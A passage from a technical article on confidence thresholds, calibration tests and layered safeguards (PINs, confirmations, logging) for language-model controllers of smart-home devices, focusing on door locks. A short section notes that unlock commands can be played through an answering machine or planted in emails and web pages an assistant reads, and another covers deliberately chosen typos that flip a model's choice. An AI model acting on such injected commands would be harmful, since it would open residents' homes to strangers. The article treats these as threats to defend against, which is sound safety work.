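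| Other commands that open the door | 20 of 9,900 (0.2%) |
| Accepted unlocks that are wrong | 20 of 100 (20%) |

At 80 correct unlocks per 10,000 commands, reducing the share of unlocks that are wrong to 0.1% would mean the controller could wrongly unlock the door only once in about 124,000 other commands. A test with 3,000 accepted unlocks would need about 375,000 commands.

Good overall calibration isn't enough either, because a small average error can hide a much larger one among the cases the software acts on. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, prove that the error among those cases is at most the average error divided by their share of all cases. If accepted unlocks make up 1% of all commands, an average calibration error of 0.001 could hide an error of 0.1 on the unlocks.

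A better-calibrated model can be less useful. When discarding irrelevant documents, the released version of Kev 0.8B had a calibration error of 0.051, compared with 0.160 for a fine-tuned version. But when Messoudi and Mansar required that at most 15% of discarded documents be relevant, they could find an acceptable threshold only for the fine-tuned version, which ranked the documents better.

### Learn-then-Test

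A builder who tries many thresholds on the same commands and keeps the best one will tend to pick one that was lucky on those commands. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, prevent this by treating each threshold as a hypothesis to test. For one action, such as changing the thermostat, a simple version works like this:

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate among accepted calls, α, and the acceptable chance that the procedure picks a bad threshold, δ. Here both are 5%.
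2. List the candidate thresholds, strictest first, before looking at the calibration commands.
3. Run the controller on the calibration commands. For each threshold, count the accepted calls, n, and the wrong ones among them, k.
4. Calculate the probability of seeing k or fewer errors in n calls if the true error rate were exactly α. This is the p-value.
5. Start with the strictest threshold. If its p-value is at most δ, approve it and move to the next. Stop at the first one that fails.
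6. Use the lowest approved threshold. If there is none, don't let the controller take this action without asking.

In symbols, the p-value is:

```
the sum, for i = 0 to k, of (n choose i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ
```

The counts below are invented.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.037 | approved |
| 0.90 | 180 | 3 | 1.7% | 0.019 | approved |
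| 0.80 | 260 | 8 | 3.1% | 0.094 | fails, so stop |
| 0.70 | 340 | 16 | 4.7% | – | not tested |

The builder should use 0.90. Choosing the lowest threshold with an observed error rate under 5% would give 0.70 instead. The 0.80 threshold fails even though only 3.1% of its accepted calls were wrong, because a controller with a true error rate of 5% would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

The procedure guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold's true error rate is no higher than α. This probability is over the draw of calibration commands. With δ = 0.05, if the builder repeated the procedure with many fresh sets of commands, at most 5% of the resulting thresholds would have a true error rate above α. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model or on whether its scores are calibrated. It applies to accepted calls as a group, so calls just above the threshold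 may have an error rate higher than α.

Because the thresholds are tested in a fixed order, testing several doesn't increase the risk of approving a bad one. To approve any bad threshold, the procedure has to approve the first bad one it reaches, and the chance of that is at most δ. But the strictest threshold may accept too few calls to pass even with no errors, which would end the test immediately. Brom and Weigang skip such thresholds. Rafe and Das instead test all 50 of their thresholds at δ/50 each, so the order doesn't matter. For the lock, with α at 0.1% and δ at 5%, this would raise the minimum number of error-free unlocks from about 3,000 to about 6,900.

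Messoudi and Mansar compared three ways of choosing a threshold for decisions such as whether to block a message. They used 47 combinations of model and data set, each with six error limits from 5% to 50%, and set δ at 10%.

| Method | Thresholds that exceeded the limit on test data |
|---|---|
| Take the scores at face value | 42.0% |
| Use the observed error rate on calibration data | 51.7% |
| Learn-then-Test | 7.8% |

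However, Learn-then-Test often found no acceptable threshold. At the 5% limit, it found one for only 10 of the 47 combinations, some of which had only a few hundred calibration examples. Brom and Weigang found a similar contrast when they drew thousands of calibration samples from the same pool of requests. Choosing by the observed error rate broke the limit too often in 147 of 190 evaluations, while Learn-then-Test did so in none. Where the limit mattered, the simple method failed about half the time. This is expected because it stops where the observed error rate just meets the limit, and the true rate is about as likely to be above the limit as below it.

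Setting a separate threshold for each action requires far more data than setting one for all actions. Brom and Weigang tried a threshold for each of 59 intents, which left about 17 calibration requests per intent. With an error limit of 1%, choosing thresholds by the observed error rate exceeded the limit in 34% to 85% of trials, and a more cautious rule accepted no requests. A builder can pool actions whose errors would do similar harm, such as switching and dimming all the lamps. Pooling unlocks with lamps would produce enough data, but the combined error rate could then look low even if many unlocks were wrong.

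### When new commands differ from the calibration set

The Learn-then-Test guarantee requires the calibration commands and future commands to be independent draws from the same distribution. Commands that use a guest's slang or refer to a newly installed lamp may come from a different one.

Small differences in the data are enough to break the guarantee. Brom and Weigang chose thresholds for a fine-tuned version of Laya, then applied them to about 3,000 requests from other parts of the same data set. The model's accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 96.5%, but with the Learn-then-Test thresholds, the error rate exceeded the 1% limit in 30% of trials. The procedure allows for 5%.

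Next they added typing errors and similar noise to the test requests but not to the calibration requests, in 12 variations across Portuguese and English. With an error limit of 5%, the thresholds for the fine-tuned Laya failed too often in 11 of the 12 variations. Those for Jev failed too often in 9, although its accuracy had fallen by only about one or two points. Learn-then-Test did no better here than a less formal rule. With the less formal rule, thresholds chosen for Jev in English were reliable in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional versions.

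A high score gave little protection against typing errors. Brom and Weigang searched for the most damaging typing error in each of 200 Portuguese requests, and that single error changed the fine-tuned Laya's answer for 27.5% of the requests. In an English example, the model classified "open temperature" as a weather question with a probability of 0.9993, but chose to play music when the spelling changed to "temprature". Random errors do less harm than these deliberately chosen ones, but a speech recognizer also makes mistakes that no one typing clean test commands would think to include.

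A builder should therefore calibrate on transcripts from the home's own microphones, with the recognition errors left in, and repeat the test when the devices, the residents or the model change. In Brom and Weigang's simulations of gradual change, choosing the threshold again at regular intervals kept errors within the limit most often when the model's performance was getting worse. Each repetition takes at least 59 accepted calls with known right answers for lamps, with a limit of 5%, and another 3,000 for unlocking. Because unlocking needs so many calls, the controller should keep asking before it opens the door.

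## How many wrong actions a gate stops

A gate can meet its target error rate while stopping hardly any wrong actions, or it can stop nearly all of them by withholding most requested actions. *T-Lens* therefore reports both the share of inappropriate calls a method withholds and the share of necessary, correct calls it withholds. Published results for other gates rarely include both figures, but readers can often calculate them.

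### Six hundred requests that fit and 200 that don't

Rafe and Das sent the same requests to eight decision models (Jev, two versions of Laya, two sizes of Kev, decider-2b, this-that-model-1.0 and Nimble-9B) and four generative models (two Qwen models, a Gemma and a Mistral). For the generative models, they either had the model write a probability for each option or read the probabilities from the likelihood of each option's label. They also scored conventional classifiers, trained on labelled examples of each task, on the same test items.

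The task closest to voice control is CLINC-150, a public collection of requests to a virtual assistant. The test used 600 requests that each fit one of 150 intents and 200 out-of-scope requests that fit none of them. For each model, the researchers used one part of the data to choose a threshold, aiming for at most 5% errors among accepted in-scope requests, then applied that threshold to the rest.

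The counts below are calculated from their rounded percentages, so the number of right answers withheld could be off by about three.

| Model | Wrong answers without a gate, of 600 | Wrong answers stopped | Right answers withheld | Out-of-scope requests stopped, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, written probabilities | 35 | 6 | 24 | 134 |
| Jev 1.13 | 52 | 26 | 22 | 138 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, label likelihoods | 53 | 26 | 52 | 167 |
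| decider-2b | 84 | 57 | 81 | 169 |
| Kev 9B | 90 | 71 | 163 | 197 |

All five gates came close to the target, with 4.7% to 5.9% of accepted in-scope requests wrong. The test was too small to confirm that any of them met it, since the upper 95% limits on those rates ranged from 6.5% to 8.0%.

Gemma's gate stopped only six wrong answers because Gemma's error rate without a gate was already 5.8%. DeBERTa-v3-large, a classifier fine-tuned on CLINC-150's training examples, got 95.3% of the in-scope requests right, so a gate with a 5% error target could accept all of its answers, including the wrong ones. To reduce wrong actions, a builder has to set the target well below the model's existing error rate.

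The trained classifier was also best at scoring out-of-scope requests below in-scope ones, with an AUROC of 0.989 compared with 0.921 for Jev. A household with many labelled commands could use such a classifier, but would have to retrain it when the set of actions changed.

On harder tasks, the gates had to withhold far more. Jev made 2,000 workflow decisions, such as whether to pay an invoice, and got 73.2% right. Its gate accepted 17% of the decisions, and 5.8% of those accepted were wrong. It stopped about 516 of 536 wrong decisions but also withheld about 1,144 of 1,464 right ones. Some decisions counted as wrong may have been reasonable, because the answer key came from another model whose own answers were consistent only 73.5% of the time.

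A confidence threshold can't help much if the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. On four social-science tasks, such as predicting whether a conversation would turn into a personal attack, no model could keep errors at 5% while accepting more than 17% of the cases, except for two models whose training data included the emotion task.

### What the 5% leaves out

The error rates above cover only requests that fit an intent. Jev's gate also accepted 62 of the 200 out-of-scope requests, all of which led to wrong actions. Adding these to the 26 in-scope errors gives 88 wrong actions among about 614 accepted requests, or 14%. The same calculation gives 6% for Kev 9B, which accepted only three out-of-scope requests but withheld far more valid ones than Jev did.

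These totals depend on a quarter of the test requests being out of scope, and a household may make such requests more or less often. Jev's 31% acceptance rate is also uncertain. When Rafe and Das resampled the requests and chose the threshold again each time, the 95% interval ran from 14% to 50%.

They then added an "out of scope" option to the list. Jev chose it for 58.5% of the out-of-scope requests and only 0.3% of the in-scope ones. With this option and a new threshold, Jev's gate accepted 39 out-of-scope requests instead of 62, and Jev still answered 92.5% of the in-scope ones.

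The "none" option helped Qwen3.6-27B much more, reducing the number of out-of-scope requests it accepted from 33 to 7. But decider-2b, this-that-model-1.0 and the smaller Kev rarely chose it, so a builder who adds this option should count how many out-of-scope requests still get through.

### Coverage with a guarantee

Rafe and Das also used Learn-then-Test to choose thresholds with at least 90% confidence that the error rate on similar requests would be at most 5%. On CLINC-150, Jev's gate then accepted 317 of the 600 in-scope requests and got three wrong. It stopped 49 of the 52 wrong answers but also withheld 234 right ones. Gemma's written probabilities gave a similar result, with 304 accepted and five wrong.

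Many other models had no coverage. On the workflow decisions, only Jev, Nimble-9B and the label likelihoods of Qwen3.6-27B had any coverage, and they accepted 8% to 16% of the decisions.

Part of the reason is that splitting the 10% chance of a bad threshold among 50 candidates leaves only 0.2% for each, so even a threshold with no errors must accept at least 122 calibration requests to pass. A builder could lower this minimum by testing fewer candidates. Gemma's label likelihoods had a different problem, because nearly all were so close to 1 that no candidate threshold separated the errors.

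### Longer lists and misleading names

When a household adds devices, the model has more options to choose from. Rafe and Das tested the effect by making the same 600 requests with 5 to 150 options.

| Model | 5 options | 20 options | 50 options | 150 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, written probabilities | 99.5% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 94.2% |
| Jev 1.13 | 99.0% | 97.5% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
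| Kev 9B | 98.0% | 95.2% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| Laya, English version | 93.2% | 85.2% | 2.0% | refused |

Laya collapsed because the list of options exceeded its input limit. The 50 options needed 302 tokens, but the English version has room for only 192, so it cut off every description and kept only meaningless labels such as "o17". It then chose mostly by position, picking from the first fifth of the list 83.7% of the time. Device names would probably preserve more meaning than these labels, but a builder should still check that the whole list fits.

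Long lists of options can also distort a model's confidence scores even when its answers stay accurate. Kev 9B comes with a temperature of 2.30, which its developer fitted on questions with few options. With 150 options, its calibration error was 0.377 at that temperature and 0.051 at a temperature of 1. A threshold chosen when a house has six devices may therefore work poorly for the same model when the house has sixty.

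Splitting a long list into stages, as Trail does with rooms, devices and operations, doesn't always improve accuracy. When Rafe and Das asked Jev to choose one of ten domains and then an intent within it, its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 67.3%. Most of the errors came from the domain question, which Jev answered correctly only 70.3% of the time. A room is often easier to identify than a domain because many commands name it, though some, such as "make it a bit warmer", don't. The drop in accuracy is a good reason to compare Trail's design with a single list.

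The labels of the options can matter even more than the number of options. For yes/no questions about the workflows, Rafe and Das kept each option's description but swapped the labels, so that "yes" stood beside the description of "no". Jev changed its choice of description for 50.5% of the questions, compared with 1.3% when it answered the same question again. Kev 9B changed its choice for 6.5%. When the labels were neutral, such as digits, swapping them had almost no effect on Jev.

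A similar conflict could arise at home if someone moves the hall lamp to the balcony and updates its description but not its name. The experiment used only two-option questions, so it doesn't show how often a model would choose the wrong lamp. A builder can test that by giving a few devices neutral names and comparing the answers.

### When a second model helps

Instead of asking the person about a doubtful command, a gate can pass it to a stronger model. This improves on the first model only if the second is more accurate on the requests it receives:

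```
combined accuracy = first model's accuracy
                  + share passed on × accuracy gain on those requests
```

On CLINC-150, this-that-model-1.0 alone got 86.3% of the in-scope requests right. It passed a quarter of them, 150 requests, to Jev, which got about 38 more of them right than this-that-model-1.0 had, a gain of about 26 percentage points on those requests. This raised overall accuracy to 92.7%, slightly above the 91.3% Jev got alone, though the difference could be chance. The combination cost 43% as much as sending every request to Jev.

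Passing 30% of the requests to Gemma-4-31B matched Gemma's 94.2% accuracy at 37% of the cost of using Gemma alone. But this-that-model-1.0 descends from a model trained on CLINC-150. Kev 9B, which had no such training, passed 56% of its requests to Jev, and the combination was no better than Jev alone and cost slightly more. On the workflow decisions, most of the smaller models forwarded nearly all of them.

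The savings are therefore doubtful for an untrained home controller. These combinations also had no way to refuse, so all 200 out-of-scope requests led to an action. A second model can prevent an action on an air conditioner that the home doesn't have only if it is allowed to choose "none".

### A filter trained on repeated calls

For written tool calls, a builder can train a separate classifier to decide which ones to withhold. *The "I Don't Know" Filter* scores the result with a simple measure:

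```
score = (right calls − wrong calls) ÷ all requests
```

The average-points measure from the MICE tests scores a withheld call as zero. Here a wrong call loses 1 point, and a builder can increase that penalty.

The training data came from the Berkeley function-calling tasks. For each task, GPT-4.1-mini wrote five new requests that should lead to the same calls. A small language model answered each request several times, and a random forest learned to predict from the differences between the answers whether all of them were correct. The forest could also use token probabilities and the model's final internal state. The researchers set the forest's threshold to maximise the score on the training requests.

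The results include only the scores before and after filtering, not the number of wrong calls removed or right ones lost. Removing a wrong call raises the total score by 1 and removing a right one lowers it by 1, so the improvement equals the number of wrong calls removed minus the number of right ones lost. If the model never abstained before filtering, its original score also gives the number of wrong calls it made.

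The table applies this to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with the filter using all three kinds of information.

| Test | Score before | Score after | Wrong per 100 before | Wrong removed per 100 | Right lost per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several functions, one call | 0.700 | 0.760 | 15 | 6 to 15 | 0 to 9 |
| APIGen, a separate set of 10,000 requests | 0.342 | 0.541 | 33 | 20 to 33 | 0 to 13 |
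| No suitable function | 0.025 | 0.229 | 49 | 20 to 49 | 0 to 28 |

In each row, the more wrong answers the filter removed, the more right answers it must also have removed. In the first row, it could have removed six wrong calls and no right ones, or all fifteen wrong calls and nine right ones. These results are about equally good for a lamp, but the second is much better for a lock. In the last row, the right response was to make no call, so a "lost" right answer would probably be a correct refusal that the filter replaced with "I don't know", which does no harm in a home.

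The wrong calls in the table may also overstate how often one execution would fail, because the researchers counted a group of repeated answers as right only if every answer was right. The test in the first row used the same functions and expected calls as the training data, with different wording, so APIGen is a better guide to unfamiliar tools.

A filter that compared only the wording of repeated answers did little to identify requests with no suitable function, raising the score on them from 0.025 to 0.042. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.217. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that likelihoods outperform repeated sampling when a test includes impossible requests.

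A filter trained on one language model often worked nearly as well on another, so replacing the controller's model may not always require retraining the filter. But the filter can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. In one case, the model was asked for the average of a list of decimal numbers and produced five calls with whole numbers. Because the calls agreed, the filter found no sign of an error. Five identical calls to unlock the door would look equally reliable to it, even if unlocking the door was the wrong action.

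### A refund of 19 cents

A decision model can also check a call that another model has already written. Eisele (2026), in *LangChain4j Decision Models*, describes such a check for a simulated shop. The request was "Refund exactly 19 cents for order 4712." For the test, Eisele supplied this proposed call:

```
{"orderId": "4712", "amountCents": 1900}
```

The call would refund €19 instead of €0.19. The checker was Tev1, a small open model patterned on Jev and running on Eisele's own computer. One question was whether the user wanted an order lookup, a refund or something else. Another was whether the proposed call matched the requested action. The second answer scored 0.936, above the threshold of 0.90, so the software accepted the call. A separate €100 limit on automatic refunds didn't stop it either.

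The general question combined several checks into one answer. The user wanted a refund, the proposed tool issues refunds, and the order number was right. Only the amount was wrong. A model can reasonably answer "yes" if it takes "action" to mean issuing a refund for that order, and a single score doesn't show which parts of the call the model considered.

This example shows that a whole call can score high even when one of its arguments is wrong. A single example doesn't show how often Tev1 misses a wrong amount. It also doesn't show that the score was badly calibrated, because about one in sixteen calls scored 0.936 should be wrong even if the scores are well calibrated.

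In a home, the equivalent mistake would be accepting `set_temperature(29)` after someone asked for 19. A validity check would also pass the call, because the device, operation and room are right and 29 is within the thermostat's range. A builder could check separately whether the device, the operation and the value match the request, and withhold the call if any of them doesn't.

Ordinary code is better for checking a stated number, because it can read "19 cents" from the request, convert both amounts to the same unit and compare them exactly. The decision model is more useful when no exact comparison is possible, such as when judging whether "a bit warmer" justifies an increase of five degrees.

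### Mistakes, missing devices and new wording

A gate's usefulness depends on the kind of error. An overall percentage combines errors that lower the model's confidence score with errors that don't.

| Error | Example | What the studies measured | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake | the wrong one of two lamps | Jev's 5% gate stopped 26 of 52 wrong answers | fairly good for text requests |
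| Unsupported request | an air conditioner the home lacks | five gates stopped 134 to 197 of 200 out-of-scope requests | good that models differ, weaker for near misses at home |
| Confident misreading of new wording | "secure the front door" taken to mean unlock it | no count of the errors that a gate stops | weak |

Low scores identify some ordinary mistakes across different methods and models. Withholding the least certain 30% of written calls raised accuracy from 84% to 90% on one of the tasks that Ye and colleagues tested, and Jev's gates worked on CLINC-150 with thresholds chosen on separate data. But the benefit varies greatly between tasks, as the workflow results show. A builder can expect some benefit for lamps but has to measure how much on the home's own commands.

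Out-of-scope requests in CLINC-150 fit none of the listed intents, whereas an unsupported request such as "turn on the bedroom AC" has a clear meaning and only the device is missing.

Trail succeeded 88.5% of the time when the registry hid a capability. That test is closer to this problem, but Masood and colleagues don't report how much of the success came from the gate.

A confidence threshold can't stop a misreading that scores above it. *T-Lens* cites earlier research in which deciding when to abstain was harder on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

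The published results for new wording don't show how often wrong actions get high scores and pass the gate. Trail got 99.4% of the original HomeBench requests right but only 70.3% of those that stated just a goal. Accuracy would fall by the same amount whether the additional errors were all refusals or all wrong actions with high scores. In the first case, the gate would have prevented wrong actions but been unhelpful, and in the second, it would have prevented none of them.

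A builder can test a gate in a particular home by counting the wrong actions that score above the threshold, separately for familiar and unfamiliar wording. Raising the threshold will help only if the misreadings score lower than the calls the household wants to keep.

### No false-unlock rate for real locks

No published study appears to report how often a language-model controller with a confidence gate wrongly unlocks a real door. The evidence for gates comes from text benchmarks and simulated homes. None of those tests use a real lock, and most don't use a microphone, so most don't cover words misheard through a closed door or a command from the television.

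Their error rates are also too high for a lock. Jev's guaranteed gate made three errors in 317 accepted requests on CLINC-150. Even if all those requests had been unlock calls from a real home, the upper 95% limit on the error rate would be about 2.4%, compared with the 0.1% assumed for the front door.

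## Other safeguards for a door lock

A confidence score estimates whether a call matches the speaker's request, not whether the speaker is authorized to make it. If a delivery driver shouts "unlock the front door" through an open window, a good controller will propose `front_door.lock.unlock()` with a score near 1, and a calibration test would count that call as correct. Better calibration can't fix this because the score depends on the words and doesn't account for who said them.

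An unlock command may come from outside the house. Tedee, a maker of smart locks, gives the example of a caller who says "Hey Google, unlock the door" to an answering machine that plays the message aloud beside a smart speaker. Someone can also plant a command in an email or web page that the assistant reads.

The score also leaves out the state of the door. A resident may clearly ask the assistant to lock a door that is ajar. The bolt slides out and the lock reports that it is locked, but anyone can walk in.

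### Seven checks for an unlock request

A builder can put an unlock request through seven checks, in this order:

| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The device exists | a call to a garage lock the home doesn't have | the front door in place of the back door |
| 2. The operation and arguments are valid | `front_door.lock.release()`, which isn't in the schema | `unlock` in response to "secure the front door" |
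| 3. The speaker has permission | a voice on the answering machine that doesn't give the PIN | a guest who has overheard the PIN |
| 4. The door's state permits it | an unlock while everyone is out and the alarm is on | an unlock for a stranger while the family is upstairs |
| 5. The score clears the threshold | Trail's unlock call with a score of 0.513 | a misreading with a score of 0.99 |
| 6. The person confirms | an unlock call when the person wanted the door locked | a "yes" said out of habit |
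| 7. The software logs the action | a wrong unlock that nobody noticed at the time | an unlock logged under the wrong person's name |

The first two checks need only the registry, the schema and ordinary code, and constrained decoding can do some of this checking. They come first so that the assistant never asks someone to confirm an action it can't carry out. Permission comes before the score because a high score can't make up for a lack of permission. No tested controller has been shown to be reliable enough to unlock a door without asking, so the fifth check only determines whether the assistant asks for confirmation or refuses.

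The person may take several seconds to answer, and the door's state can change in that time, so the software should read the state again before it sends the command. Amazon defines three states for a lock: locked, unlocked and jammed. None of these shows whether the door is ajar. Detecting that requires a separate contact sensor or a lock that can sense it.

Logging comes last in the table, but the software should start the log entry before it sends the command and add the result afterwards. Otherwise a crash could leave the door open with no record. The software should also log refusals so the owner can spot patterns such as five failed requests in a row at 3 a.m.

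### DS-IA: filter the intent, then check the call

*Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, March 2026) presents DS-IA, a framework that automates the first two checks and splits the work into two stages.

In the first stage, a language model reads the command along with the home's devices and their current states, and labels the command valid, invalid or mixed. The software refuses an invalid command at once. For a valid or mixed command, the model writes the calls in the second stage, and ordinary code checks in turn that each call's room exists, that the device is in that room, and that the device has the requested operation. The code replaces any call that fails a check with an error marker and keeps the rest.

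In one DS-IA example, a single request covers a bedroom reading lamp, a kitchen dehumidifier and the front door lock. The kitchen has no dehumidifier, so DS-IA turns on the lamp, locks the door and reports the failed part to the person.

The three rules don't cover permission or the value in a call. For example, `balcony.light.set_brightness(150)` would pass them, so a builder needs a separate range check.

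Jin and colleagues tested DS-IA on HomeBench with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Their baseline is the same model with worked examples in its prompt.

| HomeBench commands | Baseline | DS-IA |
|---|---|---|
| Possible single actions done right | 66.96% | 50.40% |
| Impossible single actions refused | 14.07% | 87.04% |
| Mixed requests entirely right | 0.49% | 24.49% |
| Whole test | 29.98% | 58.56% |

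DS-IA refuses far more impossible commands but gets a sixth fewer of all possible single commands right. At these rates, it would handle more single commands correctly than the baseline only in a home where more than about 18% of them were impossible. In HomeBench, about half are impossible. For a lock, the trade could still be worthwhile if the additional failures were refusals rather than wrong actions, but the results don't show how many were. A stronger model may help more than a second stage, since o3-mini with worked examples had already done better than DS-IA on both possible and impossible single commands in the tests by Li and colleagues.

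The first stage also contributed less than it appears to in the table. On a subset of 1,000 commands, DS-IA refused 88.69% of the impossible single actions, and a version without the first stage refused 83.29%. Most of the improvement over the baseline therefore seems to come from the second stage, including its prompt. However, the baseline's scores match those Li and colleagues published for the full test set, so the baseline and DS-IA may not have been tested on the same commands.

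The first stage is still needed to catch substitutions. In one HomeBench case, a person asked to change the setting of the dehumidifiers in a store room that had none. SAGE, an earlier home assistant that alternates between reasoning and using tools, changed the setting in the study instead. DS-IA's rules would have passed that call because the room, device and operation were all real. DS-IA avoided the error because its first stage compared the request itself with the registry.

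Jin and colleagues also measured whether DS-IA asks questions at the right time, using GPT-4o-mini on SAGE's own set of 50 tasks.

| Kind of task | Success means | SAGE | DS-IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | finishing without a needless question | 42.86% | 71.43% |
| Ambiguous | asking the person | 75.00% | 75.00% |

DS-IA finished more clear tasks on its own than SAGE did, but it was no better at recognizing when it had to ask. Jin and colleagues attribute SAGE's low score mainly to repeated questions. However, they don't report how many questions either system asked, and a clear task could also fail because the system took a wrong action.

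DS-IA avoids some clarifying questions by using the devices' states to infer what a person meant. If one bedroom lamp is on and the other is off, "turn on the lamp" must mean the one that is off. The same inference is risky for doors. Suppose the front door is already unlocked and the back door is locked. A resident at the front door, who doesn't know this, says "unlock the door", and the controller unlocks the back door. A builder should therefore exclude locks from this inference.

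### What Google, Amazon and Home Assistant require

The large platforms don't rely on the model's confidence to protect a door. They mostly rely on a PIN.

Google's *Secondary User Verification* requires device makers to use a PIN for unlocking if they want their integration certified. A yes-or-no confirmation is enough for locking, but Google doesn't recommend it for security devices in general. The maker can also consider other evidence, as in one of Google's examples, where the assistant challenges the speaker only if no key fob is near the door.

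Those rules apply to Google Assistant, which Google is replacing with Gemini, and the rules under Gemini are less clear. Tom's Guide's *Gemini for Google Home is out of beta* quotes Google as saying that the Gemini app's home extension can't unlock a door, and adds that it can't complete any action that needs a PIN. Nuki, another lock maker, tells customers that Google Home voice commands currently can't lock or unlock its locks, because of the switch to Gemini and the PIN requirement. But August's *Integrating with Google Home* still describes a door unlocking after the user speaks a PIN. A household should test its own lock and speaker before relying on either account, preferably before switching to Gemini, since Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* warns that a home can't go back to Google Assistant afterwards.

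On Alexa, unlocking is off by default. Amazon's developer documentation, last modified in September 2026, tells lock makers to enable it in the Alexa app before they test a lock. Home Assistant's *Amazon Alexa Smart Home Skill* adds that Alexa then requires a four-digit spoken PIN. When the feature was new, Consumer Reports found that the owner had to re-enter the account password to turn on unlocking, and that three wrong PINs turned it off. Three guesses at a random four-digit PIN have a 0.03% chance of success, so a visitor is much more likely to overhear the PIN than to guess it. Schlage (2023) advises customers to change the PIN regularly.

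Home Assistant users can also keep Assist from accessing the lock by not exposing it, and Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* recommends exposing as few devices as possible. Other companies' assistants have different defaults. According to Home Assistant's *Google Assistant*, a manual setup exposes every supported type of device, including locks, unless the owner changes the setting. Google Assistant can lock the door without a PIN, but it can't unlock it until the owner sets one. The Alexa connection also excludes nothing by default, so a lock hidden from Assist may still be visible to Alexa.

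Commands can also reach the lock indirectly. Home Assistant turns the scripts that an owner exposes to a language model into tools the model can call. If a script called "guests arriving" turns on the hall light and unlocks the door, the model could unlock the door without access to the lock itself. Schlage notes that Alexa routines can include unlocking too. The builder should apply the seven checks to every command that reaches the lock, whatever the person said to start it.

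None of these PIN rules identifies the speaker. Amazon's *Understand Smart Home Security Add-ons* explains that each request carries a token giving access to the customer's device account. That token doesn't prove who spoke. Wyze tells owners that anyone speaking to a Google Home device can unlock their Wyze lock with the PIN. Voice recognition could limit who can do this. Google already lets households restrict camera history searches to people whose voices it recognises, but its description of Gemini for Home mentions no such option for locks.

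For now, a builder who needs to know which resident opened the door should use something other than the voice assistant. Google's Home app lets owners create a separate passcode for each resident, as well as guest passcodes that work only on chosen dates. A cleaner's code can stop working at the end of the day, whereas ending the cleaner's access with a shared spoken PIN would mean changing the PIN for everyone.

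### Asking in a way that people will notice

Confirming every unlock takes a few seconds each time, and people may stop listening to the question because the answer is almost always "yes". A household that unlocks its door by voice four times a day would hear about 1,460 questions a year. If 1% of the unlock calls were wrong, only about 15 of those questions would need a "no". If people wrongly approved one in five of the bad calls, the door would open by mistake three times a year. Confirming lamp commands as well would make this worse, because it would train people to approve everything.

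The wording of a confirmation also determines which errors it can catch. A person who said "good night, secure the front door" will answer yes to "Are you sure?" even if the controller has misunderstood, because the question doesn't mention what it is about to do. Google's sample exchange for unlocking has a similar weakness, since the assistant asks only "Can I have your security code?", which names neither the door nor the action. Someone who wanted the door locked could easily assume that locking it required the code, and give the PIN that unlocks it.

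Another of Google's examples is better. The user asks for an air conditioner's heating mode without giving a temperature, and the confirmation question includes the device, the mode and a setting of 28 degrees, so the user learns the temperature before it takes effect.

For the front door, the assistant could say, "The front door is locked. Unlock it? Say your PIN to confirm." This prompt names the door, its state and the action, and the PIN serves as both permission and confirmation. Because "lock" and "unlock" sound alike, the prompt says the door is already locked, so a person who only wanted it locked knows they don't need to do anything more. Requiring the PIN instead of a "yes" also prevents a voice on the television from approving the tool call by accident.

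The software should use a fixed template to build the confirmation question from the proposed call and the lock's reported state. If the language model wrote the question, it could repeat its misreading and ask "Shall I secure the front door?" while the pending call was `unlock`. The approval should apply only to that call. In Google's system, the assistant sends the whole command again with the PIN attached, so the lock's software can compare it with the original and reject it if the door or the operation has changed.

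A phone avoids some of these problems. It can show the door's name and the action on its screen, and nobody overhears a PIN that the resident types. Google's app can also store the passcode on a particular phone so that unlocking the door takes one tap, but then anyone who picks up the phone while its screen is unlocked may be able to open the door.
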